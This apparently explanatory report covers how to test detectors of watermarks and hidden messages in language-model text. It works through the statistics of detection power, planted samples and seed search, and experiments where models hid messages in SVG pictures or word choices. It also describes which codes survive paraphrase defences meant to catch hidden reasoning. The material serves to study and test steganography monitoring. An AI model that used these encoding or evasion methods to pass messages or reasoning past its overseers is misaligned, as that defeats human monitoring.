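Separate scoring does better here because pooling dilutes a few strongly marked replies with many unmarked ones. Pooling does better when every reply carries a faint code. If all 100 replies are 52% green, the pooled test almost always detects the code, while separate scoring detects it only about 27% of the time. A tester who doesn't know how the claimed code is spread across replies can run both tests at a false-positive rate of 2.5% each, with some loss of power. The planted samples should then vary in the share of coded replies as well as in strength.

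Dilution can also happen inside a text, when somebody rewrites part of it. *WaterMax* (Giboulot and Furon, 2024) gives a power formula for its watermark that multiplies the signal by the share of token scores that survive editing. The same holds for a green-list count. If half the scores survive, a green rate of 60% becomes 55%, and the test needs about four times the text.

### How many planted samples are enough

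A test that catches all 60 planted samples could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the true rate were m, the chance of no misses in 60 independent samples would be (1 − m)^60. At m = 5% that chance is 4.6%, so with 95% confidence the tester can rule out miss rates above about 5% but not lower ones. The rule of three, a shortcut for this calculation, puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/N after N samples with no misses. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 samples without a miss.

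If there are misses, the tester can use the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. For x misses in N samples, the upper end is the value of m that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{N}{i}m^i(1-m)^{N-i} = 0.025$$

If a test produces x misses, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is the rate at which x or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which x or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. Three misses in 60 give a measured miss rate of 5% and an interval from 1.0% to 13.9%. Thirty misses in 600 give the same measured rate but a narrower interval, from about 3.4% to 7.1%.

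A tester drawing a conclusion from a null result should use the low end of the estimated range for the test's power. After three misses in 60 samples, the tester can claim a power of at least 86%, not 95%. Claiming at least 95% power requires at least 59 samples with no misses. The samples also have to be independent. Sixty replies to the same prompt may share most of their wording, and would then provide much less evidence than 60 independent samples.

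### Checking the false-positive rate

The rule of three applies to false alarms as well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector flagged none of about 500 human-written texts, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, nearly 200 times the rate predicted for z = 4. *TANGO* (2026), which describes a watermark for models that fill in a text's words in any order, also reports no false alarms in 500 texts and gives an exact upper limit of 0.74%. This limit is slightly higher than the rule of three's 0.6% because the two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.

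In a much larger check, Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens with ten different keys each, for one million tests per setting. False alarms were far more common than the z-score formula predicted. One article, about a genus of thrips, ended in a long run of the same few formatting tokens, and the green-list detector gave this unwatermarked text a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

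Repeated text breaks the formula's assumption that tokens are independent, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had warned. Fernandez and colleagues fixed this by scoring each distinct window (the current token plus the tokens that determine its green list) only once per text, and they replaced the normal approximation with the exact binomial calculation. The false-positive rates then matched the predictions almost perfectly, except for a version of the watermark that uses one green list throughout. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same effect of repeats. The threshold needed for a 0.1% false-positive rate stayed above the theoretical value of 3.09 when the detector counted repeats, but settled at that value when it ignored them.

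Dependence can also lower the scores. In the *TANGO* experiments, strings of random tokens had an average z-score of −0.07, close to the expected zero, but ordinary web text averaged −0.46 because the colours of nearby tokens were correlated. With that shift, a nominal 5% test would flag only about 2.6% of unmarked web texts and would miss more of the faint planted signals.

Running the detector with many wrong keys is an easy way to reveal such problems. Each wrong key gives the same text new green lists, which no real watermark can match, but any distortion from repeated phrases remains. If the right key scores higher than 999 wrong ones, the p-value is one in 1,000, without assuming that scores are normally distributed.

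A key can also bias the test by chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* notes that one key's green lists may happen to favour common phrases, which might raise the green rate in unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%. This hardly matters in a 200-token passage, but a 5% test with that key would flag about 26% of unmarked texts at 10,000 tokens and about 94% at 100,000 tokens. The researchers therefore tried 50 keys on unmarked texts for each configuration, picked the one whose p-values were most evenly spread, and confirmed the choice on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

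The inverse-square rule has a practical limit because more text averages out chance fluctuations but not a constant bias. A tester who collects a huge sample to look for a very faint code may end up measuring a quirk of the key or of the baseline text.

### Why the threshold comes first

Testers often set the threshold from data instead of a formula, by scoring unmarked texts and choosing the value that, say, only 1% of them exceed. *ChainMark* (2026) reports that this brought false positives below 1%, while the detector still caught at least 95% of the marked texts.

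Such a threshold depends on the sample used to set it. *Watermarking* (2026) simulates 60 rounds of calibration, each with 500 marked and 500 unmarked examples and a target miss rate of 10%. The average miss rate was between 9.4% and 10%, but the rate varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. A tester with one such calibration set could have a true miss rate of 7% or 13%. When the calibration texts were not comparable with the texts under test, the detector missed between 80% and 99.8% of the marked texts.

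The tester has to fix the threshold before scoring the contested material, because both error rates are calculated for a particular threshold. If the text scores z = 1.5, a believer might lower the threshold to 1.4 and announce a code. The false-positive rate is then higher than the 8% for a fixed threshold of 1.4, because the believer would have lowered the threshold further for a lower score. If the text scores 2.0, a sceptic might decide to accept only a 1% false-positive rate, raise the threshold to 2.33 and report a null result. At a 60% green rate and 200 tokens, that change cuts the power from 89% to 70%, so the sceptic can no longer quote the 89% figure.

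A careful tester also decides in advance how much text to collect, whether to pool replies or score them separately, and how to treat repeated phrases. Collecting replies until the score crosses the threshold will produce more false alarms than planned. The tester sets the threshold on one group of unmarked texts, checks the false-positive rate on another, measures power on the planted samples, and only then scores the contested text.

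### The best that a test with the key could do

The worked figures belong to one simple watermark and its detector. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, derived the lowest miss rate that any watermark and keyed detector could achieve together. They require the false-positive rate to stay at or below α whatever the unmarked text happens to be. If the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the lowest possible miss rate is

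$$\beta = \sum_x \max(P(x)-\alpha,\ 0)$$

where P(x) is the probability that the model writes the whole text x. A person might write the same words by hand, so the detector may flag any given text under no more than a share α of the possible keys. If the model writes that text more often than α, the detector has to miss the excess. Suppose a model can write only three texts, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The excesses are 1/4 and 1/12, so even the best detector misses a third of the marked texts.

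The limit soon falls to zero as the model has more freedom in what it writes. Five even choices between two words produce 32 equally likely texts, each with a probability of about 3.1%. With α at 5%, no text exceeds the cap, so the lowest miss rate is zero. The key selects one of the 32 texts, the model writes it, and the detector checks for an exact match, which an unmarked text would pass at most 3.1% of the time. But editing a single word breaks the match. He and colleagues describe their constructions as mainly existence results for whole texts, which would need adapting before a model could use them token by token. Allowing the watermark to distort the model's probabilities can also lower the limit.

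A payload makes detection harder. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026) proves that if the mark carries one of M possible messages, the cap on each text falls from α to α/M. A 16-bit payload has 65,536 possible messages, so the ideal scheme needs 21 even choices instead of five, or about one extra choice per bit.

The inverse-square rule doesn't hold for every watermark either. Huang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023) that the number of tokens needed can grow as slowly as (1/h) log(1/h), where h is the average entropy per token. If h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the text needed grows 20-fold at this rate, compared with 100-fold under the inverse-square rule. The proof assumes that each token is drawn independently from the same probabilities, which isn't true of real prose.

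The saving is possible because evidence in predictable text can be rare but strong. When the program in Aaronson's scheme picks a token that had only a 1% chance, the number the key gave that token averages about 0.99, so a few surprising words can reveal the watermark. A green-list detector has no such strong evidence because each token is only green or red. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* notes that, for this reason, the count of green tokens already contains all the information its more elaborate tests could use.

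Some newer watermarks are harder to detect in exchange for other benefits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study textGrain, a scheme that makes replies less repetitive by keeping some randomness in the model's choices even after the key is fixed. They consider long texts of n tokens in which only a fraction 1/n^a of the tokens still carries the mark after human editing, and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as 1/n^b. They prove that no test can work for textGrain with its basic settings if a + b exceeds 1/2. The corresponding limit for Aaronson's scheme is 2a + b = 1.

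If the uncertainty doesn't shrink, b is zero and both limits are a = 1/2. The surviving share then has to stay above roughly 1/√n, or about 1% of a 10,000-token text, which matches the inverse-square rule. The schemes differ when the text is also predictable. If a and b are both 0.3, about 6% of the tokens in a 10,000-token text would still carry the mark, and the model's likeliest choice would have a probability of about 94%. This is within the limit for Aaronson's scheme but outside it for textGrain. The limits describe what happens as texts grow longer, so the tester still has to measure power at a given length with planted samples.

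## How are messages that a model is told to hide used to check a decoder?

To check a decoding test, a tester can write a payload, tell a language model to hide it in ordinary-looking text or pictures, and give the result to a decoder that doesn't have the code. This method, called instructed steganography, works whether the decoder is a program, a person or another model. The tester then scores the decoder by comparing its answer with the known payload. A standard watermark can't be used for this because it carries no payload.

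A simple example is an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell the message. A model told to hide "HELP" might write, "Harvests were late this year. Every barn stood half empty. Locals blamed the wet spring. Prices rose before winter." A decoder that reports "HELP" scores a hit, and one that reports nothing scores a miss. A decoder that reports some other word has both missed the planted message and produced a false one, so the tester should record wrong answers separately from missing ones.

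The payload should be hard to guess. A decoder that recovers half the letters of a famous quotation can guess the rest, so its score will overstate how well it reads unfamiliar messages. Random strings avoid this problem. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, so a decoder that returns the right one almost certainly read it rather than guessed it.

### Checking that the message is there

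Models make mistakes when they hide messages. If the third sentence of the acrostic began "Farmers blamed the wet spring", the initials would spell "HEFP" instead of "HELP". A decoder that read the initials correctly would not report "HELP", and a careless tester would count the model's mistake as the decoder's. The tester therefore has to check that every sample encodes the payload in the intended way before scoring the decoder. For an acrostic, a short program can collect the initials and compare them with the payload.

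Longer messages are more likely to contain a mistake. If a model places each letter correctly 98% of the time, it gets a 34-letter message entirely right only about half the time. The tester has to decide in advance whether one wrong letter invalidates a planted message, and how many wrong letters to allow in the decoder's answer.

Suppose a tester asks for 100 hidden messages, the check finds that 80 of them are really there, and the decoder recovers 60. The model and the decoder together succeeded 60% of the time, which estimates how often one model could get a message through to another. The decoder's power is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and this is the figure needed to interpret a null result.

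The tester needs to check for each message with the intended code rather than a second decoder. Keeping only the messages that another decoder could read would remove the hardest ones and make the measured power too high. When the model invents its own code, the tester can ask it to write the code down and then keep that description from the decoder. The tester still has to apply the code to the sample, since a model may describe a code correctly but carry it out badly. The tester also needs to check the exact version that the decoder will receive, because converting a file can destroy the message.

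### Fifty messages in fifty pictures

Bryan Chan and three colleagues from the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship published an experiment of this kind, *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, on the forum LessWrong on 21 October 2026. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages, one per picture. Fable draws by writing SVG, a text format that lists each shape with its position, size and colour. The researchers supplied the messages but let the model choose how to encode them. They then showed each picture, without its SVG source, to a new Fable session and asked whether it contained a message and, if so, what the message was.

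The messages came in 15 languages and eight categories, including instructions, names and quotations, according to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026). The article says the work has not been peer reviewed.

In 33 of the 50 pictures, Fable drew a row of similar objects and encoded each letter as an object's height, with taller objects for letters later in the alphabet. The most common scene, used in 23 pictures, was a city skyline at night in which each building represented a letter and each group of buildings a word. In another picture, the heights of stars above a mountain lake spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module" from left to right. Other pictures used the tilt of objects, Morse code, colours, or patterns of lit and unlit elements.

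Clubic reports how many messages each decoder recovered. One of the decoders, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also hid 50 messages of its own. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, an approximation that gives slightly narrower ranges than the exact method.

| Hidden by | Read by | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | New Fable 5.1 session | 39 of 50 (78%) | 65% to 87% |
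| Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 of 50 (88%) | 76% to 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 71% to 92% |

All three scores are out of 50, so a failed plant counts as a decoder's miss. Some plants may well have failed. Clubic says height codes generally remained readable in a screenshot while colour codes were mostly lost, so a message could be present in the SVG source but missing from the picture the decoder saw. Chan and colleagues show one example from each of five families of codes, and the new Fable session read all but one, which had its message in the fill colours.

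The source files would allow a proper check. In the source of one skyline, for instance, the first two buildings have heights of 9 and 6, which stand for "i" and "f", the ninth and sixth letters of the alphabet. A tester could read all 50 messages from the source files this way, then measure the same shapes in the finished pictures to see which messages survived.

Even without that check, Astra's score helps to separate the two kinds of failure. Astra recovered 44 of Fable's 50 messages, so at least 44 of the pictures were readable. The new Fable session recovered 39. It failed on 11 pictures and Astra on only six, so at least five of Fable's failures were its own misses. The other six could be failed plants or messages too hard for either model. Fable's power was 89% (39 of 44) if all six were failed plants, and 78% (39 of 50) if every plant worked. The table's intervals don't include this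 uncertainty, since they only account for chance variation from testing only 50 pictures.

Astra's lead over Fable is weak evidence that Astra decodes better. Both models were tested on the same 50 pictures, so only the pictures that exactly one model could read help compare them. In the best case for Astra, it read every picture Fable did plus five more. If the models were equally good, the same model would be the one to read all five about 6% of the time. Any picture that only Fable could read would weaken the evidence further.

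Of the 50 pictures, 33 also use the same kind of code, based on height, and 23 of those are skylines, so a decoder that knows this one method can get a good score. A breakdown by type of code would be more useful to a tester than the overall 78%, because a claimed message may use a code that appears only once or twice among the planted messages. Astra's pictures add some variety. Astra never used height when given Fable's instructions, according to Clubic, and hid 18 of its messages in Morse code. Heute also mentions Braille patterns in windows, but notes that neither model invented a completely new kind of code.

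### What the decoder knew before it looked

The researchers in this experiment hinted to the decoders that a picture might contain a message by asking them about it. Clubic reports that the instructions also told the decoders not to assume anything. Without a hint, a model may not search at all. Clubic cites a Gizmodo report about a user who had to ask Fable and Astra very leading questions before they found the sentence in the stars. Arab 48 mentions a user on X, possibly the same person, who couldn't reproduce the results with the same models.

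Anecdotes like these can't provide a miss rate, but they are a reason to apply the 78% only to prompted searches, in which the decoder is asked about hidden messages and has the tools to measure the picture. A model that describes thousands of pictures for some other purpose has, at most, searched them unprompted. It could miss almost every message, so its failure to mention a code is weak evidence that the pictures contain none.

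A tester can measure the effect of a prompt's wording by asking a decoder "Does this contain a message?" about some planted pictures and telling it "Describe this picture" for others. The contested pictures then need the same wording as the planted ones. Leading questions are a particular problem when the tester already knows the answer. If the tester asks whether the heights of the stars mean anything, the question gives away part of the code, and a correct answer no longer shows that the decoder could have found the message by itself.

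Leading questions can also create false alarms. A decoder asked "What is the hidden message?" may report one in a picture that has none. Chan and colleagues asked more neutrally whether there was a message, but their outline of the set-up mentions no pictures without one, and all three scores come from pictures made to hide something. The scores therefore don't measure how often the decoders would report a message that wasn't there.

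### A decoder that can try many readings

Blank pictures matter more for a flexible decoder than for a fixed test. A model that makes up rules as it goes has many chances to find a message by luck, while a program that only reads the initials of sentences has one. The Fable session that decoded the lake picture, for example, planned to look for patterns in the stars, the ellipses of the moon's reflection and the trees, and also enlarged the moon. It wrote short Python programs to measure what it saw, then looked for a rule that fitted.

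A decoder that can examine four kinds of object, apply five kinds of code and read in two directions has 40 possible readings. If each reading has a 1% chance of producing an apparent message from a blank picture, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one false message is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. To keep that chance at 5%, each reading would need a false-positive rate of about one in 800.

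Short messages are especially easy to find by luck. Word-game dictionaries accept roughly a thousand of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings. A random string therefore has about a 6% chance of being a word, and 20 random strings have about a 71% chance of including at least one. A grammatical sentence of 34 letters is much harder to find by luck, provided that one simple rule produces every letter. If the decoder may skip some objects, change the rule halfway through or correct the spelling, it has far more than 40 readings to choose from, which makes even a long message less convincing.

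Regular spacing can also mislead. In the lake picture, the decoder found that the vertical coordinates of all 34 stars were exact multiples of five. If the coordinates were random whole numbers, that would happen about once in 6 × 10^23 pictures. But a model that writes its own coordinates may tend to use round numbers, and then many pictures with no hidden message would show the same pattern. The readable sentence is much better evidence of a code than the spacing.

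The tester can settle such questions by asking the same model for ordinary pictures of night skies and skylines and giving them to the decoder with the same instructions. Any message the decoder reports is a false alarm, whatever rule it used. This works even if nobody knows how many rules the decoder tried. Its tool calls record some of them, but it may have considered and dropped others without running code. If the decoder reports no messages in fifty of these pictures, its false-positive rate could still be up to about 6%.

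### Searching four billion seeds

The number of readings in a search over random seeds is known exactly. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole sequence. A model run again with the same prompt, settings and seed will normally produce the same text. A 32-bit seed has 2^32 possible values, or about 4.3 billion.

In *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026), the sender chooses a seed that represents a message and lets the model write as usual. The receiver, who has the same model, tries every possible seed to find the one that produced the text. The model isn't told to hide anything, so this isn't instructed steganography, but searching through seeds raises the same problem of chance matches.

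To test a seed, the program works out the model's probabilities at each step and lays them end to end between 0 and 1. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" has 0.4, a random number below 0.6 produces "overcast" and a higher one produces "grey". When the text says "grey", a seed whose number at that step is 0.72 scores a hit, and one whose number is 0.31 does not. The score of a seed s is its total number of hits:

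$$H(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[u_i(s)\in I_i\right]$$

Here u_i(s) is the seed's random number at step i, and I_i is the interval that belongs to the token in the text. The bold 1 is 1 if the number falls inside the interval and 0 otherwise.

If the receiver knows the prompt, the intervals are exact and the true seed scores a hit at every step. A wrong seed survives each step with a probability equal to the width of the interval, which is the token's probability, so a token that is certain removes no seeds. If every token had a probability of 0.5, an average of 0.03 wrong seeds out of 4.3 billion would remain after 37 tokens. At a probability of 0.9, it would take about 240 tokens to reduce that average to 0.05.

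Mächtle and colleagues tested this on 750 texts of up to 500 tokens from six small or medium-sized open models and recovered the right seed in 84.5% of them. The rate was 97.3% for English news stories and 56.7% for computer code, where nearly a quarter of the tokens were practically certain. The researchers' own program set each seed, so none of the 116 failures came from a planting error such as a misspelled acrostic. In 44 cases the search ran out of time, usually because the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. In the other 72, the search finished without finding a unique seed, typically because the text contained too few real choices. More computing time might help with the 44, but if several seeds produce the same text, no decoder can identify the one the sender chose.

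Without the prompt, the receiver has to estimate the probabilities, for example by giving the model an empty prompt. On average, the estimated intervals covered about two-thirds of the true ones. Even the true seed therefore misses at some steps, so the program looks for the seed with the most hits. A tester who uses this search on a contested text must decide how many hits are enough.

If a wrong seed had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test, about 4,300 of the 4.3 billion seeds would pass by chance. To keep the chance of any false match at 5%, the tester has to divide 0.05 by the number of seeds, 2^32, which gives a limit of about 1.2 in 10^11 per seed. Mächtle and colleagues also try each seed in three positions, unshifted and shifted by one token either way, to allow for differences in how the text splits into tokens. That triples the number of tests and lowers the limit to about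 3.9 in 10^12 per test.

A tester who had to try 4.3 billion possible keys would need a threshold of about 6.7 standard deviations for a single position, instead of the 1.645 usually used for one test at 5%. For the green-list watermark with a green rate of 60%, that tester would need about 1,700 tokens for 95% power, compared with 265 for a tester who knew the key.

A search that returns the best seed will give an answer for any text, just as Stegbreak found a candidate password for every image when its dictionary was large. In a text that no seed produced, the best of 4.3 billion wrong seeds would typically score about 6.2 standard deviations above the average. A single wrong seed would score that high only about once in four billion tries, but a search this large should find such a score by luck. The tester can therefore set the threshold from the best scores that the whole search finds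 in several hundred unmarked texts of the same length, rather than from the odds for a single seed.

When Mächtle and colleagues searched for the seed without the prompt, they almost never found the true one from 100 tokens of text. Accuracy rose most steeply between 300 and 600 tokens, and for most combinations of model and text type it reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens. The exceptions were mainly in code, where the search never succeeded for two of the six models. A null result from a 100-token reply is therefore almost no evidence that the reply has no hidden message, even if the tester has the right model and searches every seed.

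The figure of 600 to 800 tokens is probably optimistic for other material. Each combination had at most ten texts, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26%. The researchers also used the settings that had worked best in an earlier experiment, including a temperature of 1.1. In that experiment, which searched a million seeds using texts of up to 1,000 tokens, the success rate was at most 74% at this temperature, between 42% and 46% at 0.7, and zero at 0.1. Shorter texts dropped out as the required length increased, so the scores at 800 tokens cover only the longer replies.

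Finding a seed doesn't show that somebody hid a message either, because any text written this way has a seed, usually one that the computer picked automatically. Mächtle and colleagues assume that the sender's message looks random, as an encrypted message would, so a tester can't tell from the seed alone whether a person chose it. Text written by people is a suitable negative control for the search, because it has no seed. To learn whether the seeds carry messages, the tester would also have to run the search on ordinary model output, where it should find seeds just as often. The tester would then have to show that the seeds from the contested texts decode into something that the ordinary ones don't.

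## What have planted channels shown about existing detectors?

Researchers have tested most common kinds of detector with planted channels. Several detectors that found nothing in the material under test also missed a planted channel, so their null results are weak evidence that the material contains no hidden messages.

### A deliberately flawed scheme as the control

*STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) describes a way to hide messages in a language model's word choices and tests whether existing detectors can find them. Three open models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, wrote comments on news articles. For each family, Fleshman collected 2,000 comments with a hidden message and 4,000 without one. Half of the unmarked comments came from the usual sampler, the program that picks words at random. The other half came from the scheme's own sampler, run on fresh random numbers with no message.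 Comparing the two halves shows how much a detector's scores vary when there is no message.

As a positive control, Fleshman ran an older hiding method, arithmetic coding, with only 12 binary digits of precision. This allows just 4,096 steps between 0 and 1, which is far too coarse and distorts how often the model uses rare words.

Four of the detectors were classifiers that took only the text as input. Of these, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Fleshman trained further to separate marked comments from unmarked ones, did best on the control. Its score is an AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random marked text above a random unmarked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

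| RoBERTa's AUC | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed control against ordinary text | 0.515 | 0.585 | 0.570 |
| Scheme under test against ordinary text | 0.503 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| Two kinds of unmarked text | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.496 |

RoBERTa detected the control, a channel with known flaws, in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. Another classifier detected it only in Llama, and the other two never did. All four scored close to 0.5 on the scheme under test. For Gemma's comments, RoBERTa's score is not good evidence that the scheme leaves no trace, because RoBERTa also missed the control in those comments.

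### Ten times fewer texts

Fleshman used 200 texts per class for the control and 2,000 for the scheme under test, and this difference affects what we can conclude from the control.

If a detector is only guessing, an AUC measured on n texts per class typically strays from 0.5 by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

The standard deviation of the AUC under chance is 0.029 for 200 texts and 0.009 for 2,000. An AUC has to reach about 0.557 to be significant at the 5% level with 200 texts, but only about 0.518 with 2,000. If the control's AUCs had stayed the same with 2,000 texts, Llama's would have been about nine standard deviations above chance and Qwen's nearly eight. Gemma's would have been 1.6 standard deviations above chance, still just short of significance.

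They would probably have risen, too. Fleshman trained each classifier on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest, so RoBERTa trained on about 160 examples per class for the control and about 1,600 for the scheme under test. A classifier that misses a pattern after 160 examples may well find it after 1,600.

Fleshman concludes that the control shows how little power these classifiers have. That is true of classifiers with 200 texts, but the control probably understates their power in the main comparison, so RoBERTa's null result is better evidence than the Gemma control suggests. Nobody can tell how much better, or what RoBERTa's detection limit is, without planting the flawed scheme in 2,000 texts per class and running the test again.

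### A detector that has the model

Fleshman also built a detector that runs the model that wrote the text. For each token in the text, it records the model's probability for that token, its rank among the alternatives and the entropy at that point. Like the seed search of Mächtle and colleagues, it also assigns each candidate token an interval between 0 and 1. It then picks a random point inside the chosen token's interval. Under ordinary random sampling, these points are spread evenly, so bunching suggests that the words were not chosen purely by chance. Fleshman then trained three standard classifiers on summaries of these numbers.

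This detector caught the flawed control in all three families, with an AUC of up to 0.67 and a z-score of up to 6.0. On the scheme under test, its AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.52. This null result is stronger evidence than RoBERTa's because the detector had found the flawed scheme in each model's text. However, the two kinds of unmarked text gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.54, so a channel that raised the AUC to only 0.53 would have looked like a difference between two unmarked samplers.

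Testers of a commercial chatbot usually can't run this detector, because the provider keeps the model and its full probabilities private. They can use only detectors that work from the text alone, and those did worst on the control.

### Counting the rarest words

Another of Fleshman's tests, designed by Cao and colleagues, counts very rare tokens. Some hiding methods round the model's probabilities, so tokens with tiny probabilities may never appear. The test picks a threshold, such as one in 65,536, and uses the model to work out how many tokens below it honest sampling should produce. If the expected number is E and the text holds O of them, the score is roughly

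$$z = \frac{E - O}{\sqrt{E}}$$

A positive score means too few rare tokens and a negative score means too many. Fleshman pooled the three families, which gave about 880,000 tokens for the scheme under test and for each kind of unmarked text.

| z-score, by probability threshold | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme under test | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Unmarked, scheme's own sampler | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
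| Unmarked, usual sampler | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

The last three rows show roughly how the test's power falls as precision increases. At 12 bits, the control produced far too many rare tokens at every threshold. At 16 bits, the test detected the control only among the rarest tokens, and at 32 bits the scores were borderline at best. The detection limit therefore lies between 16 and 32 bits of precision.

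The right-hand column also shows that a test can detect an excess of rare tokens without being able to detect their absence. Honest sampling should produce fewer than two tokens this rare in the whole collection. If a scheme could never produce any, O would be 0 and z would be √E, which is only 1.3 and below the usual threshold of 1.645. A z of 1.3 implies an expected count of about 1.7, and an honest sampler with that average would produce none about 18% of the time. By the rule of three, the expected count must reach 3 before a complete absence is significant at the 5% level, which would take about 1.6 million tokens. The scheme under test scores −0.2 in this column, which is evidence that it doesn't produce too many of these tokens, but not that it can produce them.

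At one in 17 million, the test is better placed. It expects about 74 tokens, so a complete absence would score 8.6.

The usual sampler scored 6.4 at that threshold although its text held no message. By the same arithmetic, it produced only about 20 of the 74 expected tokens. Fleshman traced this to a flaw in the software. To draw a token, the program keeps a running total of the probabilities in a number format with about seven significant digits, and the smallest probabilities are lost to rounding. The test correctly detected that tokens were missing, but a tester who read the score as a sign of steganography would have accused anyone using this standard software.

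The text from the scheme's own sampler served as a closely matched negative control. It came from the same models and articles, held no message, and had unremarkable scores, so the problem had to lie with the usual sampler and not with the test's expected values. Fleshman found another such difference between text generated with 64-bit and with 16-bit arithmetic. A tester with both versions of the model can tell the two apart after enough comments, so unmarked samples should come from a model running at the same precision as the contested text.

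### An average that hides a miss

Fleshman's positive control used a single hiding method at a few levels of precision. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) planted three quite different channels in the same 104 replies and ran one detector on all of them.

In the rank channel, a program restricts each token to some of the model's eight most likely choices, so that every token carries one bit. The synonym channel replaces a few words with near-synonyms and hides one to four bits in a whole reply. The Unicode channel inserts characters that take up no space on the screen. Before the test, the researchers kept only the plants they could decode exactly. Their detector combined a scanner for invisible characters with 17 measurements of the text, such as its predictability under two other language models.

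The AUC over all samples was high, at 0.904, but a tester can learn much more from the scores for each channel and the share caught at a strict and a looser threshold. The counts at the looser threshold can be calculated from the published scores.

| | AUC | Flagged, strict threshold | Flagged, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonym | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
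| Unicode | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Unmarked replies | | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

At the strict threshold, the detector flagged one of the 104 synonym-coded replies and one unmarked reply, so passing the test does not make a reply less likely to contain a synonym code. The exact 95% confidence interval for the detector's power against synonym codes runs from almost zero to about 5%. But its pooled power at the same threshold is 50%, because it caught 156 of all 312 plants.

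The pooled AUC is no better guide, because it depends on which channels are included. Each channel has the same number of samples and shares the same unmarked replies, so the pooled AUC is the average of the three: (0.986 + 0.725 + 1.000) / 3 = 0.904. Leaving out the Unicode samples, which any program can find by searching for a handful of characters, lowers it to 0.856, even though the detector hasn't changed. Adding more easy channels to the test set would raise it.

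Even within one channel, an AUC can mislead, because it summarizes performance over all thresholds and a tester uses only one. The detector's AUC on the rank channel was 0.986, which is close to perfect, but at the strict threshold it missed half of the rank codes. At the looser threshold it caught every rank code and most synonym codes, but it also flagged a third of the unmarked replies.

If this detector finds nothing in the output of a chatbot suspected of hiding a code in its choice of synonyms, the relevant power is 1%, or 69% if the tester accepts 35 false alarms in 104.

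### Rewriting the text to remove a code

A tester can also check for a hidden code by paraphrasing the text. If a model's written reasoning contains a code that helps it solve problems, paraphrasing should destroy the code and its benefit. Anthropic used such a test on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In this test, another model paraphrases Opus 4.6's reasoning, and the testers then train one copy of an earlier version of Opus 4.6 on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrase. If both copies do equally well, the testers conclude that Opus 4.6 didn't depend on a hidden code.

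The conclusion holds only if the paraphrase removes the code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* checks this with six planted codes. A model learned to write summaries of loan applications that secretly showed whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide from the summary whether to grant the loan. By design, the right decision was to grant the loan to every English applicant and to no Welsh applicant. Judging by the finances alone would give the right decision about 70% of the time. Before any paraphrasing, the trained model read all six codes without error.

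The researchers then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries per code. They used a mild prompt, adapted from the one used in Anthropic's method, to ask the paraphraser for a rewording that kept all details. They used an aggressive prompt to tell it to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure as well.

| Planted code (English / Welsh) | Accuracy after mild rewriting | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting |
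|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals / in lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered list / dashes | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" / "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active voice / passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary / sceptical memo with invented risks | 100% | 95% |
| Facts read favourably / unfavourably | 100% | 100% |

The two codes at the bottom of the table survived both kinds of rewriting almost untouched. Both use the summary's claims about the applicant, which a good paraphrase keeps. A tester who relied on paraphrasing would therefore have found no effect and might have concluded that there was no code. The mild prompt completely removed only one of the six codes. It also left the headings code fully readable, although a reader can spot the capital letters at a glance.

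The 38% accuracy for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing between two answers. If the two nationalities were about equally common, the paraphraser may have reversed the code instead of deleting it, for instance by replacing each word with the other. A reader who reversed every answer would be right 62% of the time.

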